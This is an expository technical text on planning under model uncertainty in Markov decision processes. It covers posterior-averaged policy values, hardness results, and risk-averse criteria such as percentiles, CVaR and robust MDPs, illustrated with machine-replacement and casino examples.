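If the simulation draws a new θ in each period, the machine's chance of surviving ten periods is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%. The chance rises to 20 / (14 × 15), or 9.5%, with one θ for the whole run, because some of the sampled machines are reliable throughout. Redrawing at every step therefore understates both the machine's expected return, which is 2.50 instead of 3.00, and its risk, with a variance of 2.4 instead of 5.3.

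Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, deliberately train policies on an objective that draws a new model at every step. They note that this objective becomes the ordinary posterior average if one model is kept for the whole episode.

### Correcting the mean model's value

Mannor and colleagues showed how to estimate the difference between the two values without sampling any models. Their main analysis is frequentist, but the paper's electronic companion gives a version for Dirichlet posteriors. The derivation below assumes that the rewards are known.

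Let T̄ be the policy's transition matrix in the mean model, X = (I − γT̄)⁻¹ the corresponding inverse, and v̄ = Xr the value in the mean model. Write the uncertain matrix as T = T̄ + Δ, where the average of Δ is zero. The inverse then expands into a series:

(I − γT̄ − γΔ)⁻¹ = X + γXΔX + γ²XΔXΔX + …

Multiplying by r gives the value in an arbitrary model:

v = v̄ + γXΔv̄ + γ²XΔXΔv̄ + …

The second term averages to zero. Dropping everything after the third term leaves

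E[v] ≈ v̄ + γ²XQv̄, where Q = E[ΔXΔ]

Most of the terms in Q vanish because errors in different rows are independent. What remains is

Q(i, j) = Σ_k Cov(T(i, k), T(i, j)) × X(k, i)

The covariances come from the Dirichlet formulas. If the policy is randomised, each action's covariance has weight π(a | i)². X(k, i) is the expected discounted number of visits to state i, starting from state k. If the process can never return to i in the mean model, X(k, i) is zero for every state k that can follow i, and uncertainty about the transition probabilities from i adds nothing to the correction. This agrees with Luis and colleagues' condition.

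The correction in the formula is positive, and the mean model's value is therefore too low, if the next states that make a return to i more likely are also the more valuable ones. This is true of the machine, because surviving leads back to the "running" state, which is the only state with any value. If the machine instead cost its owner 1 per period until it broke, the mean model would overestimate the value, giving −2.50 when the posterior average is −3.00.

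For the machine that earns 1, the correction is γ²v̄³ times the posterior variance of θ, or 0.81 × 15.6 × 0.032 ≈ 0.40. This raises the estimate from the mean model's 2.50 to 2.90, which closes about four-fifths of the gap to the exact average of 3.00. With 40 records, the mean model gives 2.98, the corrected estimate is 3.07, and the exact average is 3.08.

The remaining error comes from the terms left out of the series. Mannor and colleagues (2004) show that these terms are guaranteed to shrink quickly if a matrix norm of Δ is below (1 − γ)/γ. This limit is 0.11 when γ is 0.9 and only 0.001 when γ is 0.999. With four records, the posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.18, so the condition often fails in the example, but the approximation still works better than the theory guarantees.

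The approximation is less accurate for the spread. Keeping only the leading term gives the machine an epistemic variance of 1.0, half the true figure. This limitation is important because the spread matters more than the correction in large datasets. As the number of observations per row, n, grows, the correction shrinks as 1/n, while the standard deviation shrinks only as 1/√n. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues suggest building confidence intervals from the approximate mean and variance, but with few data, such an interval could be much too narrow.

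### A Bellman equation for the epistemic variance

Luis and colleagues calculate the epistemic variance with an equation that works backwards from state to state. Their "uncertainty Bellman equation" is

U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ T̄(s, s′) U(s′)

U(s) is the epistemic variance of the value of state s. The local term u(s) is the variance of the next state's average value in the mean model, minus the variance of the next state's value within each sampled model, averaged over models. If rows are independent and no states repeat, the solution is exactly the posterior variance. In a small example that meets these conditions, it gives the correct 15.7 for the starting state, while an older equation gives an upper bound of 21.3.

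The machine does not meet the second condition, so the equation gives an epistemic variance of about 0.91, less than half the true 2.0. Luis and colleagues acknowledge that a Dirichlet prior violates their assumptions and can lead to negative variances, which they prevent by setting a floor on u(s). They designed the equation to guide exploration, and it worked well for that purpose even in a maze with loops. But estimating u(s) already requires a set of sampled models, so if the goal is only to evaluate one policy, it is simpler and more accurate to take the variance of the policy's values across those models.

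### The same calculation in health economics

Health economists use a very similar method called probabilistic sensitivity analysis. They often compare treatments using Markov models in which patients move between a few states, such as well, ill and dead, and each treatment corresponds to a fixed policy. The transition probabilities come from trials and other studies of limited size.

The traditional check is to change one or two inputs at a time and see whether the preferred treatment changes. *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis using Monte Carlo simulation*, a paper on medical decision trees, calls this cumbersome when more than two inputs vary at once. Instead, it gives every probability and every utility (a number for how good an outcome is) its own distribution, set by a best estimate and one end of a 95% confidence interval. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every input and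 evaluates the tree. Spiegelhalter and Best (2003) combine this method with Markov models and Bayesian estimation in a single framework for analysing cost-effectiveness.

When an event has more than two possible outcomes and each probability has a separate distribution, the sampled probabilities may not sum to one. Analysts commonly avoided this by splitting the event into a chain of two-way branches. Briggs, Ades and Price (2003), in *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Trees with Multiple Branches*, recommend the Dirichlet distribution instead, because the probabilities in each draw sum to one, and they use it to generate complete transition matrices for a Markov model. They also point out that a Bayesian prior solves the problem of transitions that never occurred in the data.

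## Choosing a fixed policy by its average value

Once an analyst can compute the posterior expected value of any policy, a natural way to choose between policies is to take the one with the highest. The analyst looks for the fixed policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ ρ(s) V(s) ]

V(s) is the value of π from state s in one sampled model, ρ(s) is the probability that the process starts in s, and E is the average over the posterior.

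The machine's owner has only two options and should keep the machine, since its posterior expected value of 3.00 is above the sale price. Larger problems have too many policies to compare one by one. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are almost 10 million deterministic fixed policies and infinitely many random ones.

### Why maximise the average?

Valdettaro and Faisal take this objective from Bayesian decision theory, which ranks decisions by their posterior expected value. The argument depends on three premises, any of which a reasonable person could reject.

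The first is that the decision-maker trusts the posterior. With four records, a small change to the prior can reverse the choice, so an owner who has no reason to prefer one prior over the other should not trust either result. If the machine's owner started from Beta(1, 2) instead of Beta(1, 1), which adds one more imaginary break, the average value of keeping the machine would fall from 3.00 to about 2.33, and selling would be better.

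The argument also assumes that the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) points out that averaging values over the posterior implies neutrality towards both the risk from chance outcomes and the risk from not knowing which model is true. The owner who keeps the machine accepts a 53% probability that it is worth less than the sale price, in return for the chance that it is worth much more.

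A decision-maker may be neutral about the risk from chance events but averse to the risk that the model is wrong. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, argue that this attitude suits an organisation that adds up its results over many similar problems. Suppose a firm owns a thousand machines of the same make. Early breakdowns and long runs will roughly cancel out across the fleet, but all the machines share the same θ, so a low θ hurts them all. *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* makes the related objection that the policy with the best average may carry a risk of intolerably poor performance. A firm might sensibly accept a lower average if such a result would bankrupt it.

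Finally, the policy must not learn after deployment. In a known MDP, this restriction does not lower the best achievable value, because some fixed deterministic policy is at least as good as any adaptive one. When the model is uncertain, each new outcome is evidence about it, which a fixed policy does not use. The restriction makes most sense when people have to commit to a policy in advance. *Computation of weighted sums of rewards for concurrent MDPs* (Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch, 2018) gives the example of designing a vaccine with only statistical information about future variants of a virus. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (Su and Petrik, 2024) notes that policies without a memory are also easier to understand, analyse and implement.

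Minimising average regret leads to the same choice of policy as maximising average value. A policy's regret in a given model is the value of the best policy for that model minus the policy's own value, and the first term doesn't depend on which policy the decision-maker chooses.

### A casino where the best policy is random

In a known MDP, randomising is never necessary. Valdettaro and Faisal use a small example to show that it can be necessary when a fixed policy has to do well on average across several models.

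A player at a casino table pays 1 for each visit, then either plays or leaves. A win pays 10 in the next period and ends the game. After a loss, the player returns to the table and pays 1 again. Leaving ends the game with no further reward. The probability of losing, θ, is 0 or 1 with equal odds, so either every play wins or every play loses. The discount factor is 0.99.

A fixed policy is a single number here, the probability π of playing on each visit. The Bellman equation for the table is

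V = −1 + 0.99π(θV + 10(1 − θ))

If every play wins, the solution is −1 + 9.9π. If every play loses, it is −1 / (1 − 0.99π). The posterior expected value is the average of the two:

J(π) = ½ [−1 + 9.9π − 1 / (1 − 0.99π)]

| Probability of playing | Value if every play wins | Value if every play loses | Average | Value in the mean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.69 | 5.83 | −3.16 | 1.34 | 3.67 |
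| 1 | 8.90 | −100 | −45.55 | 7.82 |

The average is highest when (1 − 0.99π)² = 0.1, which gives π ≈ 0.69. Both deterministic policies are worse. (Valdettaro and Faisal's text puts the value of never playing at 1, but their formula gives −1, the cost of the one visit.)

Randomising helps because the player has no memory. A player who could remember would play once and leave after a loss. A fixed policy treats the tenth visit like the first, so a player who always plays will stay at a losing table forever. Playing with probability 0.69 still gives a good chance of collecting the 10 if the table pays, and the player leaves a losing table after about three visits on average.

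Always playing has the highest value of any policy in the mean model, 7.82, because θ is 0.5 and a player who loses has an even chance of winning next time. Under the actual posterior, always playing has the lowest average value of any policy.

This posterior is as extreme as possible, whereas a Dirichlet posterior would give some weight to values of θ between 0 and 1. If θ were uniform, Beta(1, 1), the best fixed policy would still be random, but it would play with probability 0.97 and be worth about 5.31, compared with 4.88 for always playing. So the mean model's policy can be nearly right or very bad, depending on how much probability the posterior gives to models in which the policy gets stuck.

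### Why ordinary dynamic programming fails

Value iteration works in a known MDP because one number per state, its value, contains everything about the future that matters for the current choice. The posterior average of the value is not enough. For the policy of always playing, averaging both sides of the Bellman equation gives

E[V] = −1 + 0.99(E[θV] + 5)

To continue with one number per state, the analyst would have to replace E[θV] with E[θ] × E[V]. But V depends on θ, since it is −100 when θ is 1 and 8.90 when θ is 0. The average of their product is −50, which leads to the true average value of −45.55, while the product of their averages is only about −22.8. The replacement turns the equation into the mean model's Bellman equation, whose solution is 7.82.

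The analyst could instead store a separate value for each sampled model and pick the action with the best average in each state. This avoids the first error but ignores that being in a state is evidence about which model is true, as Su and Petrik point out. A player who is back at the table must have lost, so this cannot be the casino where every play wins. The two casinos are equally likely at the start, but a player who always plays makes one visit to the winning table and, with discounting, the equivalent of 100 visits to the losing one.

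The correct weight for each model therefore depends on how often the policy visits the state in that model. The derivative of the objective makes this explicit:

∂J / ∂π(a | s) = E[ d(s) × Q(s, a) ]

In each model, d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in s and following the policy from then on. Su and Petrik prove a version of this formula for problems with a fixed number of steps.

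In the casino, choosing to play rather than leave on a given visit gains 9.9 at the winning table and loses 0.99 / (1 − 0.99π) at the losing one. These amounts must be weighted by the expected discounted number of visits to each table. If the current policy is never to play (π = 0), there is one visit at either table, and playing looks better because 9.9 exceeds 0.99. If the current policy is always to play (π = 1), the loss is 99 on each of 100 discounted visits to the losing table, and leaving looks far better. An algorithm that always switches to the better action would therefore alternate between the two policies forever. The weighted gain and loss are equal only at π ≈ 0.69.

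### How hard is the exact problem?

An analyst who draws N models from the posterior and weights each by 1/N has a multi-model MDP, the operations research term for a set of MDPs with the same states and actions for which one policy must be chosen. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton proved in *Multi-model Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best policy for a fixed number of steps is NP-hard when the policy may depend on the time step and the state but not on earlier outcomes. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

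Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch reached the same conclusion for the discounted setting used here, with fixed policies that may be random. Their proof needs only two models. It translates a logic puzzle, in which one has to make a list of clauses true by setting variables to true or false, into a policy problem:

1. Each variable has a state with two relevant actions. One leads to a stream of rewards in the first model and to nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse. Choosing an action sets the variable to true or false.
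2. Each clause has a state in which the policy picks one of the clause's three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false". This choice leads to the state for that variable in one model and to a dead end in the other.
3. A clause earns its full reward only if the policy picks a condition that agrees with the value it has chosen for the variable. Randomising over a variable's value earns less.

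The policy can reach a certain target value only if some assignment makes all the clauses true, so a fast method for finding the best policy would also quickly determine whether such an assignment exists. The problem is hard because we must choose one action per variable without knowing which model applies. If we could use a different policy for each model, finding the best one for each would be easy.

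Randomising helps only in the discounted version with fixed policies. When the policy may depend on the time step, the process visits each combination of state and time at most once. The objective is then linear in the action probabilities for any single step, and a linear function is highest at an extreme, so some deterministic policy is optimal. In the casino, the player can return to the table and must use the same π each time, so the objective is nonlinear in π.

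In Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch's construction, the two models differ in many rows at once, so learning one row would reveal all the others. Independent Dirichlet rows don't have this property. The proof therefore covers the general problem of choosing a policy for a finite list of models, but it does not settle how hard it is to maximise the exact average over a product of Dirichlet distributions. These results also don't apply to adaptive policies, which pose a different problem. Replacing the average with the worst case does not avoid the difficulty, since *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that the worst-case version can be NP-hard with only two sets of transition probabilities.

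NP-hardness describes only the worst instances of a problem. Buchholz and Scheftelowitsch found that simple local searches usually gave optimal or almost optimal policies on their test problems, and that the best deterministic policy was usually as good as the best randomized policy they could find. This suggests that a hospital unwilling to choose treatments at random would usually lose little by using a deterministic policy.

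Exact methods exist for moderately sized problems. *Policy-based branch-and-bound for infinite-horizon Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Ahluwalia, Steimle and Denton, 2021) presents one that first finds the best policy for each model separately and averages their values, which gives an upper limit on the value of any shared policy. The method then requires the same action in every model, one state at a time, and discards any branch whose upper limit is below the value of the best shared policy found so far. In the casino, the first upper limit would be 3.95, the average of 8.90 and −1. But the method searches only deterministic policies, so it would choose leaving at once, with a value of −1.

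### Approximate methods

The approach that takes the least computation is to solve either the maximum-likelihood model or the mean model with one run of value iteration. Both models ignore the spread of the posterior, though the mean model includes the prior.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, approximate the posterior expected value with a second-order expansion, like the correction to the mean model's value described earlier, and search for the policy that maximises the approximation. Valdettaro and Faisal object that this works only when the posterior uncertainty is small. The casino example supports their objection. A second-order expansion puts the value of always playing at 5.73, which is below the mean model's 7.82 but far above −45.55, and always playing is still the best policy under the approximation.

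Christos Dimitrakakis proposed multi-sample backward induction in 2011. It draws a set of models and runs value iteration on all of them together, averaging over the models at each step to choose a single action for each state. He designed it for a different purpose, to come close to the value of the best adaptive policy when beliefs change slowly. His guarantee requires on the order of 1 / (ε(1 − γ))³ sampled models, where ε is the tolerated error and γ is the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.999 and an error of 0.01, that is about 10¹⁵ models. Valdettaro and Faisal used 32,768 when they tested the method on their gridworld.

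Su and Petrik's own algorithm corrects the weights. For the current policy, it computes the joint probability of each model and state at every time step. It then works backwards through the time steps, using these probabilities as weights to choose the best action in each state. It recomputes the weights for the new policy and repeats. Because the policy may vary with time, the algorithm cannot cycle as in the casino, and the average value never falls from one round to the next. It stops when no change in a single state can improve the policy, though changing two states at once still might.

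Valdettaro and Faisal's Algorithm 2 keeps the policy fixed over time and allows it to be random. It gives every pair of state and action an adjustable score z(s, a), and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

π(a | s) = exp z(s, a) / Σ exp z(s, b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The algorithm then repeats four steps until the policy settles.

1. Draw a small batch of models from the posterior.
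2. Solve v = (I − γT)⁻¹ r for the current policy in each model.
3. Average the values over the batch and the starting states.
4. Change each score slightly in the direction that raises this average.

The third step gives an estimate of J(π). A computer can differentiate this estimate exactly because the solution in step 2 is a smooth function of the policy. The policy-gradient methods common in reinforcement learning instead estimate the derivative from simulated trajectories.

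If the models were drawn only once, the policy could overfit them. Optimising for a single sampled casino, for example, would lead the player either always to play or never to play. Drawing new models at every step lets the errors average out, and the method converges to a local maximum of the true objective if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

A policy that starts out almost deterministic will barely change, because softmax derivatives are close to zero when one action has nearly all the probability. Valdettaro and Faisal begin with the mean model's policy but give its preferred action a probability of 90% and divide the remaining 10% among the others. In the casino, the player would start by playing 90% of the time. The derivative there is about −37, so the probability of playing would fall until it reached 69%.

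### How much difference does the method make?

Su and Petrik tested several methods by choosing a policy using one set of models sampled from a posterior and evaluating it on another set from the same posterior. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the problem. In a pest-control problem with 51 states, 5 actions and 1,000 models in each set, the mean model's policy had an average return of −704. Keeping a separate value for each model with fixed weights improved this to −542, and also correcting the weights improved it to −361. A decision-maker who knew the true model would have averaged −168. The corrected method took about 70 minutes, compared with 28 for the mean model.

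In the other problems, the mean model did almost as well as the alternatives. The three methods scored 201, 203 and 204 on a river-swimming problem, and all scored 323 on an inventory problem. An analyst can't assume that a more elaborate method will be worth the extra effort, but can easily check by computing each policy's average value on a new sample of models.

Valdettaro and Faisal compared fixed policies in the gridworld from their uncertainty experiments. For each dataset size, they generated 50 datasets and calculated the posterior expected value of each method's policy. Gradient ascent consistently beat the maximum-likelihood policy and the second-order method, and its advantage was greatest when data were scarce. It also beat multi-sample backward induction, except with large datasets, where the posterior concentrates on one MDP and backward induction becomes ordinary value iteration.

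Gradient ascent maximises the posterior expected value directly, so this experiment mainly tests whether the optimisation works. To test the policies' true performance, the researchers also generated random MDPs with 5 states and 5 actions, drawing the transition probabilities from a flat Dirichlet distribution. They collected data by trying every action in every state n times, with n ranging from 1 to 10. For each n, they generated 250 MDPs, chose policies from the data and ran them in the true MDP.

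Gradient ascent again did best with little data. The maximum-likelihood and mean models could lead to much worse policies, though both improved a lot as the datasets grew. The second-order method was slightly worse than gradient ascent throughout. The maximum-likelihood model is weak on the smallest datasets because, after a single trial of each action, it gives the one next state observed for that action a probability of 1. With a uniform prior, the mean model gives that state a probability of only 2/6 and each of the other four states 1/6.

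The test favoured Bayesian methods in one respect. The true MDPs came from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which a uniform prior matches exactly. When the prior is correct, a policy's true performance must equal its posterior expected value on average over many MDPs and datasets. Agreement between the two measures is therefore little evidence of how the policies would perform if the prior were wrong, which is a serious concern in the sepsis application.

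With more data, the mean model's policy could be slightly better than the one from gradient ascent, even on the objective that gradient ascent maximises. This is probably because the best policy is then close to deterministic, while a softmax policy always gives inferior actions some probability and noisy steps leave it slightly short of the maximum. Valdettaro and Faisal suggest computing the posterior expected value of both policies and using the better one. This adds little work because gradient ascent already starts from the mean model's policy.

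## Guarding against unfavourable models

The policy with the best average value can still do badly in many of the sampled models. A decision-maker who worries about those models can keep the same posterior but use a criterion that gives more weight to low values than to high ones.

### Cautious criteria

The percentile criterion starts from a small probability δ of disappointment that the decision-maker will accept, such as 10%. Each policy's score is the highest value y that it reaches with posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, and the best policy is the one with the highest score:

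maximise y over policies π and numbers y, subject to Pr(V ≥ y) ≥ 1 − δ

Financial analysts call this score the value at risk. In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021) see a practical advantage in knowing the score before deployment, because if y is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or try another approach. With δ at 50%, the criterion maximises the median. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz note that requiring 100% confidence is the same as planning for the worst case.

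The percentile ignores how bad the remaining models are. Two policies with the same tenth percentile get the same score, even if one is merely disappointing in the worst tenth of models and the other is ruinous. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging the value over the worst δ share of models:

CVaR = maximum over y of { y − E[max(y − V, 0)] / δ }

The maximum occurs when y is the percentile, so CVaR equals the percentile minus the average shortfall below it in the worst models. A decision-maker who wants some protection but still cares about the average can maximise w × average + (1 − w) × CVaR.

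In a fourth approach, the analyst defines an ambiguity set, a collection of plausible models, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the set. This approach ignores the weights that the posterior gives to individual models.

### Keep the machine or sell it?

For the machine with four records and a sale price of 2.7, the criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Value of keeping | Decision |
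|---|---|---|
| Value in the mean model | 2.50 | Sell |
| Posterior average | 3.00 | Keep |
| Median | 2.61 | Sell |
| Tenth percentile | 1.60 | Sell |
| CVaR, worst 10% of models | 1.43 | Sell |
| Equal mixture of average and CVaR | 2.21 | Sell |
| Worst case in the central 90% interval for θ | 1.45 | Sell |

The table uses the same data and posterior throughout and changes only the criterion for choosing a policy. An owner who wants the best average result should keep the machine, while one who wants a value that the machine will reach with 90% probability should sell it. Planning with the mean model also leads to selling, but because it leaves out the benefit of machines that turn out to be reliable, not because it guards against bad outcomes.

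The case for keeping the machine depends on a few very good models. Without the best 8% of models, the average falls to 2.70, the same as the sale price. In the weighted mixture, keeping the machine is better than selling it only if the average has a weight of more than about 81%.

Caution matters less as data accumulate. With 40 records in the same proportion, the tenth percentile is about 2.4, so a cautious owner would still sell. With 400, it is about 2.85, and the owner would keep the machine whether they used the average or the tenth percentile to decide.

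### Bad models and bad luck

These criteria all apply to a policy's expected return under each model, not to the return from a single run, so they guard against uncertainty about the model but not against chance variation between runs.

If the owner knew that θ was exactly 0.75, every criterion in the table would give 3.08, and the owner would keep the machine. But a machine that breaks after one or two periods earns only 1 or 1.90, so there is a 44% probability of earning less than the sale price. The tenth percentile of the return is 1, and an owner who dislikes that risk might sell.

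*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Han, He and Liu, 2026) shows how risk aversion changes a policy even when the probabilities are known. In its example game, ten coins each land heads with probability 0.6, and the player can bet on whether the next toss of all ten will show more or fewer heads than the last. A player who maximises average winnings abstains only after six heads, while one who cares about the worst 20% of outcomes at each step abstains after any number from two to seven.

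Han and colleagues let the decision-maker choose a separate attitude to each source of risk, using an "inner" risk measure for chance within a model and an "outer" one for the posterior over models. In their example, a policymaker wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but does not know the true distribution of incomes. The inner measure takes the average income of the poorest 5% in each possible distribution, and the outer measure then averages over the half of the distributions where that figure is lowest. Pooling the two sources of risk would give the average for the poorest 5% under the policymaker's overall beliefs, which offers no specific protection against those beliefs being wrong.

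Ghavamzadeh and colleagues point out that value at risk usually refers to chance outcomes. A reader who sees the term in a paper on MDPs therefore needs to check which kind of uncertainty it covers.

### Why percentiles are hard to optimise

The percentile of a sum is generally not the sum of the percentiles. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) notes that the percentile of a policy's value therefore generally does not satisfy a Bellman equation.

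The analyst also faces a difficult combinatorial choice. Suppose they draw 100 models and want the highest value that a policy can reach in at least 90 of them. The policy may do badly in the other ten, but the analyst does not know in advance which ten to give up on, and there are more than 17 trillion possible sets. Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the transition probabilities. Their proof does not specifically cover independent Dirichlet rows, though Song and colleagues consider exact optimisation difficult in that case too.

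For Dirichlet posteriors, Delage and Mannor propose maximising the second-order approximation to the posterior average, the same one that fails in the casino. Let N* be the number of recorded transitions for the state and action with the fewest. The percentile reached by the resulting policy then falls short of the best possible one by an amount of order

1 / √(δN*)

The approximation contains no penalty for risk. It works with large datasets because the posterior spread of each policy's value shrinks, bringing the average and the percentile closer together. Quadrupling the data halves the error bound. The objective is not convex, so a search can get stuck at a local maximum, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report that global search methods find useful policies in practice.

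With little data, the approximation can lead to the wrong decision. It puts the value of keeping the machine at 2.90, which is above the sale price, when the tenth percentile is only 1.60. The bound also depends on the least-tried action, so it is useless if any action has no records.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the percentile with a worst case, which can be easier to compute. The analyst builds an ambiguity set that contains the true model with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, then finds the policy with the best worst-case value over that set. The policy's true value is at least this worst-case value whenever the set contains the true model, and therefore with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. The best achievable percentile is therefore at least as high as the worst-case value.

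Robust MDPs are also NP-hard in general, but they become tractable if the ambiguity set is rectangular. This means that the set has a separate part for each pair of state and action, and that any combination of rows from those parts is allowed. An imaginary adversary can then pick the worst row for each pair without regard to the others, which gives a new Bellman equation:

v(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ × min over p in the set for (s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) }

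Value iteration solves this in much the same way as an ordinary MDP.

Rectangularity allows every row to be unfavourable at once. This is very improbable when the Dirichlet rows are independent, although rectangularity seems natural in that case because learning one row gives no information about the others. The usual way of guaranteeing overall confidence adds to the caution by requiring the set for each pair to contain the true row with probability 1 − δ/(SA). With the 18,800 pairs in the sepsis data and δ at 10%, that probability is 99.9995%.

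### Why credible regions can be too cautious

The standard ambiguity set for a row is a credible region, which contains a stated share of the posterior probability. Analysts often define this region as all lists of probabilities within some L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) of the posterior mean.

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a single transition. The process moves to one of three final states, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The posterior is Dirichlet with parameters 10, 10 and 1, and the decision-maker wants 80% confidence.

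If p is the probability of the bad state, the expected return is 0.25 − 1.25p. The posterior of p is Beta(1, 20), so p exceeds a number x with probability (1 − x)²⁰. That probability is 20% when x is 0.0773. The 20th percentile of the return is therefore 0.25 − 1.25 × 0.0773, or 0.153.

The credible region gives a much lower figure. Lobo and colleagues estimate from 100 posterior samples that an L1 region containing 80% of the posterior probability has a radius of 0.277. The worst model in the region moves a probability of 0.1385, half the radius, from a good state to the bad one. This raises p from its mean of 0.048 to 0.186 and reduces the return to about 0.02. (The paper prints 0.17 for the percentile and 0.025 for the credible region. The differences are probably due to sampling error and rounding.) The posterior probability that p is above 0.186 is only 1.6%, so a decision-maker who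 asked for 80% confidence gets more than 98%.

The extra caution comes from uncertainty about how probability divides between the two good states. This division does not affect the decision, because both states have the same reward. But it is the most uncertain feature of the posterior, and the region has to be wide enough to cover it.

The problem gets worse with more states. Lobo and colleagues show that when there are enough data for the posterior to be roughly normal, any credible region must extend too far in at least one direction. By their formula, a 95% region is about 1.9 times too wide in that direction with five possible next states and 5 times too wide with fifty.

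In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Russel and Petrik reshape the set to fit the decision. If the analyst knew the value of each next state, the ideal set would exclude only the lists of probabilities whose average value is below the desired percentile. In the example, this set contains every list in which p is at most 0.077, and the worst case is exactly 0.153. In a longer problem, the values of the next states depend on the solution, so the set has to work for many value functions. Russel and Petrik intersect the ideal sets for all of these functions and compute a close outer approximation to the result.

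Behzadian and colleagues keep the distance-based region but give each next state its own weight, which makes the region narrower in the direction that affects the value. They prove that the loss from using a robust MDP is at most the region's width in that direction, divided by 1 − γ. In their version of the same example, the weights raise the guaranteed return from −0.06 to 0.16. The 0.16 is slightly above the exact percentile, so it must include some sampling error.

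The set's shape also matters when it contains action values instead of transition probabilities. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) represents uncertainty with a group of neural networks that each estimate Q(s, a). An older method takes the lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 10. Under either network, choosing between the actions with a coin flip is worth 5, but combining the lowest estimates gives 0. Chenreddy and Delage avoid this by allowing only mixtures of the networks' estimates, or by fitting an ellipsoid that accounts for how the estimates vary together.

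They tested these sets on two small problems, using datasets collected by policies with different attitudes to risk. Machine Replacement is about when to replace a deteriorating machine, which has ten states, and RiverSwim is about whether to struggle upstream towards a distant reward. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, the results were:

| Problem | Transitions per state | Lowest estimate for each action | Ellipsoid covering 90% of estimates |
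|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Replacement | 10 | 84 | 90 |
| Machine Replacement | 100 | 97 | 95 |
| RiverSwim | 10 | 47 | 60 |
| RiverSwim | 100 | 96 | 98 |

With 1,000 transitions per state, the two methods were within a point of each other on both problems. The better shape therefore helped mainly when data were scarce.

### Caution once or at every step

The percentile criterion applies caution once, to the value of the whole policy in each model. A Bayesian risk MDP applies it again at every step. For a fixed deterministic policy, the equation is

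V(s) = r(s) + γ × [δ-percentile over the posterior of Σ T(s, s′) V(s′)]

For each state and action, Lobo and colleagues' algorithm calculates the reward plus the discounted next value in every sampled model, and takes a low percentile of the results. It then chooses the action with the highest percentile in each state and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Methods of this type have a Bellman equation, so value iteration works, and the analyst does not have to construct an ambiguity set. They can also use another risk measure, such as CVaR, instead of the percentile.

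For the machine, applying the tenth percentile at every step gives 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.416), or 1.60, the same as applying it once. The results agree because only one row is uncertain and a lower θ is always worse. Replacing the percentile with the average gives 2.50, the value under the mean model, as does redrawing θ in every period.

When more than one row is uncertain, using a cautious estimate for each makes the overall estimate more cautious than any single one. Suppose a component earns 1 if it survives two stages, and each stage has its own survival probability with a Beta(4, 2) posterior. Without discounting, the value is the product of the two probabilities, and its tenth percentile is 0.22. Applying the tenth percentile at each stage gives 0.416 × 0.416, or 0.17, which is about the fifth percentile of the value.

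Song and colleagues prove that the repeated version gives a valid lower bound on the ordinary percentile if the analyst uses the stricter level 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/S) at each step, where S is the number of states. With six states and δ at 10%, each step uses the 1.7th percentile. The penalty shrinks as data accumulate. For a row with n observations, it is roughly cσ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the next state's value and c depends on the percentile (1.28 for the tenth).

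Lobo and colleagues compared their algorithm with robust MDPs on problems with Dirichlet priors. They chose policies using one set of posterior models and calculated the fifth percentile of each policy's value on another:

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Weighted L1 region | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Unweighted L1 region | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |

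Changing the region's shape accounts for most of the improvement on the inventory problem, while using no region helps more on the pest control problem. The training and test models came from the same posterior, so the experiment mainly tests how well each method optimises the percentile.

Another reason for repeated caution is time consistency. A plan that is best under a single overall percentile today may no longer look best tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens. Lin and Zhou (2023) prefer the repeated version for this reason in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*. Their version also updates the posterior within the plan, so it produces an adaptive policy, whereas Song and colleagues keep the posterior fixed while calculating each policy.

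### What caution costs

The main objection to cautious criteria is that they give up good outcomes to avoid bad ones that may be unlikely. Lin and Zhou make this argument against worst-case methods, whose policies may perform poorly in the most likely situations.

Guarding against an unfavourable model can mean giving up gains much larger than the losses avoided, as in the casino example. Under any percentile below the 50th, a policy is judged only by its return at the losing table, so the best policy is never to play. Compared with playing 69% of the time, never playing saves the player 2.16 if the player would always lose and forgoes 6.83 if the player would always win, and the two cases are equally likely.

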